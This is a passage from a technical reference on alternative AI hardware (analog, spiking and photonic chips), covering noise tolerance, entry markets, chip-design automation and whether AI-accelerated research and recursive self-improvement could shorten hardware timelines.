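The computing cost was small. Retraining Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, took 96 old V100 GPUs about 230 hours, not counting the time to generate the text. Based on Büchel and colleagues' comparison with newer GPUs, that equals about 3,700 hours on one A100, which would cost roughly $7,400 at an assumed $2 an hour. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of weights, retraining a 70-billion-weight model would cost about $140,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that for every release, but nobody has shown that the method works as well at that size.

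### Cheaper ways to cope with noise

Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. If the original is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used this method on Llama 3.1 8B and raised its accuracy on a reasoning task under analog noise from 38% to 71%, still about 15 percentage points below the digital version. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) train such corrections while the main weights stay fixed on the analog arrays, which suits phase-change memory because most cells never need rewriting.

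Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, avoid training altogether. Their main idea is to store a rotated version of each matrix. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ undoes it, then

Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x

so the analog array can multiply by RW and digital circuits can undo the rotation afterwards. Suppose four outputs would be 10, 0, 0 and 0. A suitable rotation turns them into 5, 5, 5 and 5, so the converter needs only half the range and can measure in steps half as large. In two of the models they examined, rotation cut the typical ratio of peak to average output about fourfold in one group of layers. That is worth up to two extra bits of converter precision, which would otherwise quadruple the converter's energy use.

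In simulations of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, scored 27.0% without the method and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% on digital hardware. The method increased the number of operations by less than 1%. In a reproduction of IBM's setup, it came within 2.7 points of the retrained models. Larger models generally recovered more of their accuracy than smaller ones, which is encouraging for frontier use. But all four language benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so they would not reveal errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning.

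The method also reduces calibration work. A model with 70 billion weights would fill about 267,000 arrays of 512 by 512, and giving every column its own scale would require about 137 million settings. Karfakis and Gupta used one scale and one converter range per array, and their model matched or exceeded the accuracy of an unmodified model with separate settings for each column.

If real chips behave like the simulations, these results make noise look like a smaller obstacle for analog memory than it did in 2025. The results may not carry over to photonics. Zhu and colleagues warn that optical errors are often correlated and depend on the data, so a model trained with independent random noise may handle them poorly. The chapter on frequency multiplexing in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, by Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, likewise notes that ways of reducing noise depend strongly on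 the hardware, so each photonic company may have to develop its own.

### Why spiking chips need different models

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies, adds and passes on a number. A spiking neuron keeps a voltage that rises with each input and leaks away over time, and it sends a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold. A transformer's numbers have to be converted into patterns of spikes before a chip built from spiking neurons can use them. The simplest code represents each number by a count of spikes, but an 8-bit number then takes up to 255 time steps. Training is also harder because a spike either happens or doesn't, so gradient descent has no smooth slope to follow.

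Software for ordinary neural networks describes calculations in separate steps, while spiking models describe voltages that change continuously. To handle this difference, *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a common format, NIR, that connects seven simulators with four chips, including Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. Each simulator and chip needs only one translator, for a total of 11, instead of the 28 needed to connect every simulator directly to every chip.

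A trained network can lose accuracy when it is moved between neuromorphic platforms. In one test, a network that recognises handwritten digits scored between 95.4% and 98.5% on every platform it ran on, but a network that reads Braille from touch sensors scored 95.0% in one simulator, 85.0% on SpiNNaker2 and 48.6% on Loihi 2.

Small differences in timing can cause such failures. Suppose a neuron has a voltage of 0.95, a threshold of 1 and an incoming signal of 0.1, and leaks 10% of its voltage at each step. If the chip adds the signal before applying the leak, the neuron reaches 1.05 and spikes, but if the chip applies the leak first, the neuron reaches only 0.955 and does not spike. In a network with feedback, one missing spike can change all later activity.

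Lava, Intel's framework for Loihi 2, makes the chip much easier to program, but it relies on synchronisation messages that do not suit models running in continuous time.

### Tools for designing photonic chips

Engineers also need software to design the hardware. Electronic-photonic design automation tools simulate, lay out and check chips that combine light and electronics. Zhu and colleagues review these tools and find them strongest for single components. Neural networks can now be 100 to 1,000 times faster than conventional simulation at predicting how light moves through a component, though they often become less accurate on larger structures.

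Optical circuits are harder to simulate than individual components. Engineers usually reduce each optical component to a simple description of its light input and output, then simulate the electronics separately. This misses interactions between the two. For example, a heater that tunes one component also warms its neighbours, and the control circuits then have to respond. Newer tools simulate the optics and electronics together, but doing so for thousands of components is still a research goal, and Lightmatter's processor has about a million.

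Whole-system simulators can estimate speed, energy use and area, including memory and converters, but they only approximate heat leakage, manufacturing variation and drift. No mature compiler exists for turning an AI model into a schedule for a mixed photonic and electronic machine.

Automatic layout of photonic chips is improving. One recent tool had a routing success rate of about 95% on large computing designs. If that means 95% of connections, an engineer would have to fix about 50 of every 1,000. Tools for checking that the finished layout matches the intended circuit are also less reliable than those for electronic chips.

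Engineers have to make chips to learn what they can't simulate. If poor predictions lead to three extra rounds of manufacturing at six months each, a company's product arrives 18 months late. GPU price-performance improves by 49% a year, so that delay alone would remove about 45% of the product's price-performance lead over GPUs.

### A maturity ladder for software

Because the readiness scales leave out the work of running new models, this reference proposes its own ladder for language models.

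| Level | What works |
|---|---|
| 1. Hand-coded demonstration | The builder's engineers or research partners run one model with custom code |
| 2. Repeatable conversion | The builder can convert several models of the same family |
| 3. Independent use | Customers can run supported models from a standard framework without the builder's help |
| 4. Broad coverage | Most current models run at competitive speed, and unsupported operations go elsewhere automatically |
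| 5. Day-one support | Leading new models run at competitive speed on the day of release |

Nvidia's B200 is at level 5, partly because developers build and test their models on Nvidia's GPUs. Lumai's Iris Nova is probably at level 2. It runs two sizes of Llama, but Lumai has not shown that customers can run their own models on it. Loihi 2 is at level 1 because researchers had to adapt a language model specially for it.

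Paid inference for one customer who wants one model needs only level 2. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers needs level 4. The ladder does not cover training, which also needs software to calculate and apply changes to the weights. Büchel and colleagues consider analog in-memory computing rather unsuitable for training, so better inference software would not bring the technology much closer to use in a frontier training run.

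### Is software the main barrier?

This view is based on past experience. Processors inside memory chips were too hard to program to run language models in data centres, and Google had trouble getting PyTorch to work well on its TPU despite its resources. A start-up has fewer engineers than Google, and it has to keep supporting new models on hardware that stays fixed.

A few companies buy much of the world's AI hardware, and most of their models are transformers. A layer of Llama uses seven matrices of stored weights and a short list of other operations, so a chip maker can ignore most of PyTorch's 2,898 functions and classes. Suppose that porting and maintaining the software takes 200 engineers at $500,000 each, or $100 million a year, and that the chip cuts computing costs by 10%. The chip then pays off only for a buyer that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing. A buyer that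 spends $10 billion would save $1 billion, while one that spends $100 million would save only $10 million, far less than the cost of the engineers.

The second view is more convincing for digital chips, as Google's success with its own framework suggests. It is also fairly convincing for analog inference, because a frontier developer has the weights, engineers and computing power to adapt its models. But relying on a few buyers is risky, because they may change their models while a chip is in development. If they switch to much longer texts, for instance, attention may account for more of the computation, and the chip may no longer be worth buying. The number of buyers matters much less for spiking and thermodynamic hardware, because there is not yet a competitive language model to port.

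## Edge devices, inference and optical links as entry markets

A chip that can't yet compete with GPUs on language models may still sell elsewhere. New technologies usually sell first where their main strength is worth a lot and their weaknesses matter little.

Suppose a new chip for recognising sounds uses 0.5 milliwatts and an ordinary one uses 10. Two AA batteries hold about 7.5 watt-hours, so they would run the ordinary chip for a month and the new one for about 20 months. The maker of a wireless alarm would pay for that, but in a data centre, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same power saving would be worth about 0.6 cents a year.

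The table gives this reference's rough estimates of what four entry markets demand.

| Entry market | Hardware it suits | Precision | Volume | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered sensors | Spiking chips | Low: enough to tell a person from a bush | Millions of chips a year | A few dollars |
| Cameras and machines that run one small model | Analog in-memory chips | Up to 8 bits | Tens of thousands to millions of chips a year | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
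| Prefill for language models | Optical processors | About 8 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy | Thousands of servers a year | No more than a GPU server for the same work |
| Links between chips and servers | Photonic transceivers | Four levels of light | Millions of modules a year | Hundreds of dollars or more per module |

### Spiking chips in sensors

Innatera, a Dutch company, launched its Pulsar chip for always-on sensors in May 2025. xpu.pub's *Pulsar Adds Hardware to Innatera's Neuromorphic AI Base* (2025) gives the chip's typical power as 0.5 milliwatts. Pulsar's neural-network engines can hold about 193,000 parameters, two-thirds of them in a conventional image-recognition engine that doesn't use spikes.

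Innatera told IEEE Spectrum that Pulsar needs 0.4 milliwatts to classify sounds and 0.6 to detect people by radar, while conventional electronics need 10 to 100. Those figures imply that Pulsar uses 17 to 250 times less power, which is short of the 500-fold saving the company advertises but still plenty for a device like a doorbell. The price also suits the market, at under $5 in volume according to Flaherty's *Innatera claims world's first mass-market neuromorphic microcontroller for the sensor edge*.

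There is less evidence of sales. In *Redefining the Cutting Edge*, an announcement on Innatera's website, Ramos (2025) claimed "real deployments" and fast-growing interest from customers. But Innatera (2026) announced evaluation hardware on DigiKey, a large electronics distributor, only in November 2026, so many potential customers are probably still testing the chip.

BrainChip, a listed Australian company, received $10,000 from customers in the third quarter of 2020, according to The Motley Fool's *Here's how BrainChip (ASX:BRN) performed in the third quarter* (2020). In the second quarter of 2026 it received $149,000. BrainChip (2026) reports revenue of $1.22 million and a net loss of $12.0 million for the first half of 2026. Only $110,362 of the revenue came from products, and the rest came from licences and development work. Its accumulated losses have reached $230.6 million.

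Those accounts mostly predate sales of BrainChip's new chip, the AKD1500. The company's *Quarterly Activities Report and Appendix 4C* (2026) describes a production run of about 60,000 chips, slightly fewer than planned because the yield was low. The German investor article *BrainChip Aktie* reports that the company has sold a quarter of its initial stock. That is 500 chips if "initial stock" means the first batch of 2,000, or about 15,000 if it means the whole run.

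Even the whole run of 60,000 AKD1500s would provide little computing capacity by data-centre standards. BrainChip rates each chip at about 0.8 trillion operations a second, so together they would have roughly the peak arithmetic throughput of 24 H100s. Even sales of millions of sensor chips could have no visible effect on the 10% yardstick.

The market research firm Yole Group expects much faster growth. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites its estimate that the market for neuromorphic sensing and computing will grow from $28 million in 2024 to $822 million in 2029 and $8.3 billion in 2034. Sales would have to nearly double every year until 2029. Even if the forecast is right, the market in 2034 will be less than a quarter of what Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost.

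Other companies in this market have already failed or been acquired. According to xpu.pub, Greenwaves, which made low-power audio chips, went into liquidation in 2025, and Snap bought GrAI Matter Labs. Large chipmakers dominate the microcontroller market and can add small AI engines to products their customers already use.

### Mythic and analog chips for small models

A factory camera may run the same image classifier for years. That suits an analog chip, because the weights fit on it and rarely change, and a small loss of accuracy is often acceptable.

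The American company Mythic built the M1076, a chip that stores up to 80 million weights as electric charge in flash memory cells and typically uses 3 to 4 watts. A language model with 70 billion weights would need 875 of these chips.

Mythic had raised about $160 million by November 2022, when it ran out of cash. Investors rescued it with $13 million in March 2023. Mythic's analog chip worked, but customers could also buy small digital accelerators that were easier to program and didn't have analog noise. In December 2025 Mythic raised another $125 million and said it would compete with GPUs in data centres as well as at the edge.

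Its return is good evidence that investors want alternatives to GPUs, but much weaker evidence for entry markets, because investors funded the move into data centres, not years of profitable camera sales.

### Prefill

Prefill is the entry market closest to frontier AI, since its customers already run large models in data centres. It suits optical processors because they can reuse each weight for many tokens.

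Prefill is also easy to separate from the rest of inference, because the server only has to pass on the stored context when it finishes. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this context takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, or 3.3 gigabytes for a 10,000-token input. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can move that in about 0.07 seconds. A B200 running at its peak rate would need about 0.6 seconds for the prefill itself, so the transfer adds little time.

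The requirements are much stricter than in a sensor, though, because the model uses the stored context for every token it produces, so an error in prefill can affect the whole answer. The competition is also stronger. Prefill needs less memory bandwidth than decode, so a digital chip built for it can use cheaper memory. Nvidia announced such a chip, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025.

Some photonics companies are going straight for data centres. Neurophos had raised $118 million by January 2026 for optical processors it presents as alternatives to GPUs, according to Verdict's *Neurophos raises $110m in Series A for exaflop-scale photonic AI chips*. If its chips work, it will have avoided spending years on a market that doesn't lead to data centres. But it has to solve problems with precision, packaging and software before it has much revenue, and $118 million is less than Mythic had raised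 when it first ran out of money.

### Why photonics sold first as links

Sending data with light requires far less precision than multiplying with it. Fast optical links commonly use four levels of brightness, which encode two bits at a time. If the levels are evenly spaced, the receiver picks the right one as long as the error is below a sixth of the full range, or 17%. Telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number requires an error below 0.2%, about 85 times smaller. Links also send extra bits that let the receiver correct occasional mistakes.

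Lightmatter's history illustrates this difference. Its founders started the company in 2017 to build photonic processors, and in 2021 it was promoting one called Envise. By October 2024, when it raised $400 million at a valuation of $4.4 billion, its main product was Passage, which connects chips with light. ServerNews describes its latest product, Guide, as a laser source for such links. Lightmatter says that enough Guide lasers for 100 terabits a second fit in one rack unit, while the usual separate laser modules would need four rack units.

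Lightmatter knows more than almost anyone about how well photonic computing works, so its choice of optical links deserves some weight. The choice suggests that the company expected links to earn more over the next few years. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a start-up needs products that earn money before its funding runs out.

The market for optical links is growing fast. OpenLight and the foundry Tower Semiconductor developed a platform for building lasers directly into silicon photonic chips. In March 2026, OpenLight (2026) announced the first volume orders for chips made on the platform, from NewPhotonics, which makes chips for links of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits a second. IO+ reports from an industry conference that Amazon's cloud division is the lead customer for STMicroelectronics's photonic chips. The head of SMART Photonics told the same conference that sales would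 rise even faster if manufacturers could make more chips.

### How GPUs got from games to AI

The GPU is the best argument for entry markets. Muir and Sheik, of the neuromorphic chip company SynSense, made the comparison in *Nature Communications* in 2025. IO+'s *Brain-inspired chips moving out of the lab and into your business* (2025) reports that they see similarities between today's neuromorphic hardware and software and the early days of GPUs in AI. They have a commercial interest in the comparison, but it is worth testing.

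Nvidia sold its first GPUs for computer games. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, using much the same operations for each, so Nvidia gave the chips many small arithmetic units that worked in parallel. When GPUs became programmable in the early 2000s, some scientists ran their own calculations on them by writing them as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let scientists program the chips in a version of C.

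In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that led many other researchers to take up deep learning. They used two Nvidia gaming cards that cost about $500 each at launch. Nvidia's data-centre sales first overtook its gaming sales in 2020, 13 years after the release of CUDA.

Gamers had already paid for the GPU's design and for the factory's experience in making it. Scientists needed new software but no new hardware, and AI researchers could build on the scientists' software. The table shows whether designs, manufacturing experience and software carry over in the same way from the two entry markets with the most new hardware on sale.

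| What carried over | GPU, from games to AI | Milliwatt spiking chip | Optical transceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Yes | No: far too little memory | No: it moves data without multiplying |
| Factory | Yes | Partly: ordinary CMOS, but older generations | Partly: similar lasers, modulators and detectors |
| Software | Yes, from science to AI | Very little | None |
| Customers | No | No | Yes: cloud companies |
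| Money | Billions of dollars a year from games | Very little so far | A large market, but for other products |

### From sensors to data centres

The chip is the weakest connection for spiking hardware, as BrainChip's own plans illustrate. In October 2026, BrainChip (2026) announced Sequora, a design for running language models with up to 3 billion weights on battery-powered devices. Sequora is a separate processor core that BrainChip expects customers to pair with Akida, its existing neuromorphic design, which would continue to handle the sensor data. Sequora saves energy by using a type of model whose memory stays the same size as the text gets longer, and a digital chip in a data centre could run that type of model too.

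Manufacturing is less of a problem. GlobalFoundries makes the AKD1500 on a 22-nanometre process (BrainChip, 2026), and TSMC makes Pulsar on a 28-nanometre one. Furber (2023) points out in *Digital neuromorphic technology* that digital designs can also use the most advanced processes. Analog designs, including part of Pulsar, are harder to move to those processes. But GPU makers already use them, so spiking chips gain no manufacturing advantage from their years in sensors.

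The software also carries over poorly. Developers can build models for Pulsar in PyTorch, but xpu.pub reports that Innatera's tools don't convert ordinary networks to run on its spiking engines. Learning to detect footsteps with spikes also does little to prepare a programmer to run a large language model with them.

In 2013, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* argued that neuromorphic computing should rely on commercial markets to drive its development, as digital processors had done. Commercial demand has been weak so far. BrainChip's revenue in 2025 was $1.89 million, according to Small Caps' *Brainchip Licenses Akida 2 IP to EDGEAI, Targeting Future Royalties*. If that revenue doubled every year, it would not reach $500 million, the cost assumed earlier for designing one data-centre accelerator, until about 2033.

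A neuromorphic company can skip the sensor market, as Sparxity has. Formerly called SpiNNcloud, it sells servers based on the SpiNNaker2 design and has raised a total of $90 million, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its progress will be better evidence about data-centre AI than sales of doorbell chips will.

### From optical links to optical processors

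Photonic links are a more plausible stepping stone to photonic processors. OpenLight offers a process design kit for its platform, so another company could design a processor with the same lasers and modulators used in links. High-volume orders for links should also show whether a factory can reliably build lasers into silicon chips. If it can, photonic accelerators would have one fewer weak point. Cloud companies that have run millions of photonic links will also be less nervous about other photonic hardware.

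Experience with making optical links may still leave component reliability well below what a photonic processor needs. A 1.6-terabit transceiver with 200 gigabits per lane has eight lanes. If each lane's modulator works with a probability of 99.9%, all eight work in 99.2% of chips. At the same probability per component, a processor with 16,000 photonic components, about as many as Lightelligence's PACE, would have all of them working in about one chip in nine million. Raising the probability to 99.999% would give a yield of 85%. Designers can add spare components and correct some faults, but a transceiver maker has little reason to pay for the improvement from 99.9% to 99.999%.

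Optical links have also improved more slowly than GPUs. A Coherent engineer quoted by IO+ said that the energy they use per bit had fallen 40-fold in two decades. That is an efficiency gain of about 20% a year, half the rate of improvement in AI chips. A photonic processor that improved only as fast as optical links would fall behind GPUs.

The boom in optical links could delay photonic processors. When factories can't meet demand, a start-up that wants a few experimental wafers has to compete with customers ordering millions of transceivers. Better links also make GPUs more useful, because more of them can work together on one model. New factories should ease the shortage later in the decade, but the stronger competition from GPUs will remain.

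### Niches that lead nowhere

A technology can succeed in a niche for decades without getting closer to the role its supporters first intended. Magnetic and resistive memories, for example, are still used mostly in microcontrollers. Gallium arsenide is a closer parallel to photonics because it found a large and profitable market.

Electrons move faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, and in the 1980s many engineers expected it to replace silicon in the fastest computers. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3, but his company went bankrupt in 1995 without selling one. Gallium arsenide then came to have a huge market in mobile phones, where it is still used to amplify radio signals.

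None of that brought gallium arsenide back into processors. An amplifier needs only a few transistors that handle high frequencies well, while a processor needs billions that are small, cheap and nearly identical. Manufacturers became very good at making the amplifier transistors and had no commercial reason to attempt processors. Silicon processors kept improving, so gallium arsenide was further behind after 20 years of successful sales than at the start.

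## Whether AI-accelerated research could shorten the timelines

The historical lags and price trends in the earlier sections come from a period when human engineers did nearly all the work. AI systems now write code, propose new circuits and arrange circuits on chips, so photonic or analog processors might arrive sooner than the past suggests, although the same systems can also improve GPUs.

### Design time and physical time

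AI can speed up calculation and programming much more easily than it can speed up a furnace.

| Step | Work that AI can speed up | Work bound by physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Device research | Literature searches, simulation, inverse design | Growing materials, making and measuring samples |
| Chip design | Layout and verification | Almost none |
| Test chips | Deciding what to change in the next version | Wafer runs of up to about five months |
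| Reliability | Modelling and diagnosing failures | Weeks or months of ageing in ovens |
| Software | Compilers, kernels and retraining | Almost none |
| Volume production | Planning and process control | Building factories, delivering and installing tools |

If a programme needs D years of design and analysis and P years of physical work, and AI makes the design work s times faster, the programme takes

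D/s + P

years. A ten-year programme with five years of each would take six years after a fivefold speed-up (5/5 + 5). Even infinitely fast design would leave five years. The saving is smaller if engineers already design the next version while they wait for wafers.

The time saved depends on how much of the work is design. A chip made from ordinary CMOS transistors might take four years, three of them for design. The same fivefold speed-up in design would cut the total to 1.6 years, a saving of 60% instead of 40%. AI could therefore shorten the timelines for reversible and thermodynamic chips more than for superconducting ones, which need new materials and new factory steps.

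AI could also reduce the number of wafer runs. In the earlier yield example, seven rounds of changes took almost three years. If better analysis let each round remove 50% of the defects instead of 30%, four rounds would be enough, and they would take 20 months even if each wafer spent as long in the factory as before.

Adding researchers can't remove all the waiting, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A robot factory could hire any number of today's engineers and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that whichever is scarcer, these tools or researchers,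 will limit progress. In photonics the tools look scarcer, since nobody can yet accurately simulate the heat and manufacturing variation in a processor with a million components.

### AI in chip design

The longest-running dispute about AI and chip design concerns AlphaChip, a Google system for macro placement, which means deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, should go. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time on a grid, then receives a score based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout is, and learns from many attempts. In 2021 its developers claimed in *Nature* that it could match or beat human experts in under six hours. The Stack's *Google DeepMind's AlphaChip AI creates three generations of TPUs* describes its use on Google's own processors.

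In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested these claims by comparing AlphaChip with human layouts and with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that make the layout worse. Both did better than AlphaChip and used far less computing power.

AlphaChip's developers had objected to earlier tests by Cheng and colleagues, partly because the testers had not pre-trained the system and had used older chip technologies. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), the developers also pointed out that their code was public and that another Google team had replicated their results. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with Google's pre-trained model, 7-nanometre designs and twice the suggested number of training rounds, and reached the same conclusion.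 Two parts of Google's program are still available only as compiled files.

The critics have the better evidence on whether AlphaChip beats older methods, because a replication inside Google can't replace one outside it. Google's use of AlphaChip suggests its layouts are good enough for real processors. But if a decades-old algorithm already places blocks well, AI can save less time at this step, which is only one part of designing a chip.

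Google's later system, AlphaEvolve, is more general. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions are changed further. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices. Google checked that the circuit still worked and added the change to an upcoming TPU, but the announcement gives no figure for the area, energy or design time saved.

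A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also reported that Substrate, a semiconductor company, had used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. These are Google DeepMind's own claims. They show AI moving from a single circuit to routine work, but not that Google now finishes a TPU sooner.

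The results for kernels are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made one kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. That implies the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel on GPUs by as much as 32.5%. Google DeepMind also claims that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which matters more for a new chip than either speedup.

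AlphaEvolve still depends on people to set up the problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, a programmer has to supply instructions, some initial code and an evaluator. For a TPU kernel, the evaluator can run the code and time it. But if nobody has built the photonic processor being designed, the evaluator has to rely on a simulator, and an automatic search may then find designs that score well only because of the simulator's errors.

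AI also currently helps familiar hardware more than unusual hardware. In the KernelGenBench tests, AI-written kernels came much closer to the baseline speed on Nvidia's hardware than on another platform. A start-up with an unusual chip has fewer code examples to give an AI system and may have no finished chip to test the code on.

### AI in devices and materials

Inverse design starts with what a component should do and searches for a shape that does it. An engineer might ask for a device that sends two wavelengths of light down different channels. The software divides the device into thousands of regions and adjusts the material in each.

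Changing 10,000 regions one at a time would take about 10,000 simulations per step. The adjoint method needs only two, one with the light travelling forwards and one with an artificial source at the output. Together, these show how a small change to each region would affect the result. The method is ordinary optimisation and doesn't require AI, although neural networks can replace some of the slow simulations.

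In 2015 a Stanford team used this method to make a wavelength splitter measuring only 2.8 by 2.8 micrometres. Other groups and foundries have since made working inverse-designed components, so the method is well established for single components. Zhu and colleagues want to extend automated design to the whole system, with software improving the optics, electronics and layout together. That would help photonic computing much more than smaller splitters would, because the converters and control circuits are the bigger problem.

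Quantum computing has benefited too. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found circuits for molecular simulations on Google's Willow processor that had a tenth of the error of earlier circuits. This gain required no change to the hardware.

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the physical work. Robots mix, heat and measure samples while software chooses the next experiment. In *AI4X Roadmap*, Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025) hope that such laboratories will connect predictions to experiments much more quickly. They also stress that AI should propose materials that chemists can make.

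The best-known claim of this kind did not hold up well. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had not discovered any new materials. The robots worked quickly, but the software misjudged many of the products, which were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than it had predicted.

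Even a reliable automated laboratory would solve only part of the problem for new chips. Carbon nanotubes, for instance, have been known for decades, but making chips from them requires purifying them and placing them on a wafer, which a machine that tests small powder samples can't do.

### Separate loops for software and chips

AI that improves AI could speed up research repeatedly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops that are often treated as one. The table gives the paper's rough estimates. The last column is the factor by which each loop could increase effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

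| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, foundries and toolmakers | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building and running factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth |

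A feedback loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each past doubling of hardware research inputs produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, well above that threshold. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. As they acknowledge, AI would add only the thinking, so the gain would be smaller.

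Their percentages, best read as informed guesses, apply after AI has fully automated the work and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They explain their reasoning in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks if it needs no new process. A new lithography machine must first be built and installed, and basic materials research can take much longer to lead to a product. The chip-technology loop is therefore slower for most alternative paradigms than for a new GPU made on an existing process.

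*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to unlimited growth within six years. The accelerated hardware programme in the first example would also take six years to finish one product.

### Whether the software loop sustains itself yet

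Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the software loop is now. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In their model it would if

R × r × a > 1

where R is the return to research, r is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and a describes how much better algorithms raise capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

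They set R at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate a at 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and scores, so r has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

The estimate of r is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. In early 2025 the gain was close to zero, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since then. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, the increase was about 9% per point, which is too little to sustain acceleration.

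The result depends heavily on how the gain is measured. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is probably too high, and a twofold gain would reduce r to about 4%. But if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, r would now be about 19%, above the threshold. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

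Other measurements point to rapid growth in AI's share of the work, but most come from the laboratories themselves:

- Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.
- Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
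- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures research progress directly. Eight times as much code can contain many changes of little value, and OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending on AI help rather than the results.

METR ran a more independent test, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the contest's 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up, and that a further 1% gain took a person roughly 16 hours. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 of computing, made only small contributions. The models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, which made the test hard, but a frontier developer's code is also hard to improve.

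All of this evidence concerns software, where an experiment may take hours. Cunningham and colleagues leave a hardware sector to future work, so even if their software loop passed the threshold, we could not use their model to estimate how soon a new kind of chip could reach the market.

### Whether new chips or GPUs would gain more

AI helps an alternative paradigm overtake GPUs only if it speeds up the alternative more than it speeds up GPUs. If AI shortened the ten-year programme to six years while GPU price-performance kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, the new chip would have to beat GPUs that had improved about 11-fold rather than 54-fold. But if AI also raised the GPU rate to 94% a year, GPUs would improve about 54-fold in those six years, and the new chip would gain nothing from being finished early. GPUs improved about that fast for a while after mid-2024, but that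 rate would be much harder to sustain.

AI-accelerated research would help thermodynamic and spiking chips the most, because they still lack a competitive language model. AI systems could search for one on existing computers, without waiting for a factory, and finding it could quickly revive either paradigm. Superconducting memory and nanotube logic would benefit less because their main problems are physical.

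Cheaper software would help nearly every challenger. In the earlier example, software costs meant that a new chip paid off only for a buyer spending more than $1 billion a year on computing. If AI did three-quarters of the software work at negligible cost, that minimum would fall to $250 million.

GPU makers, however, can use AI-written kernels on millions of chips already in data centres, and they have the money, design data and factory access to try new circuits first. Over the next few years, AI will probably do more to raise the standard that alternatives have to meet than to speed up their development.

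That could change once CMOS has less room to improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology can improve by a factor of about 100 within the current paradigm, and by about a million in total as it approaches Landauer's limit. This limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At 40% a year, a 100-fold improvement would take about 14 years. If AI tripled the pace, it would take less than five. The CMOS performance that alternatives must beat would then stop rising much sooner, although a better digital transistor could still supply some of the remaining improvement.

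### If transformative AI comes first

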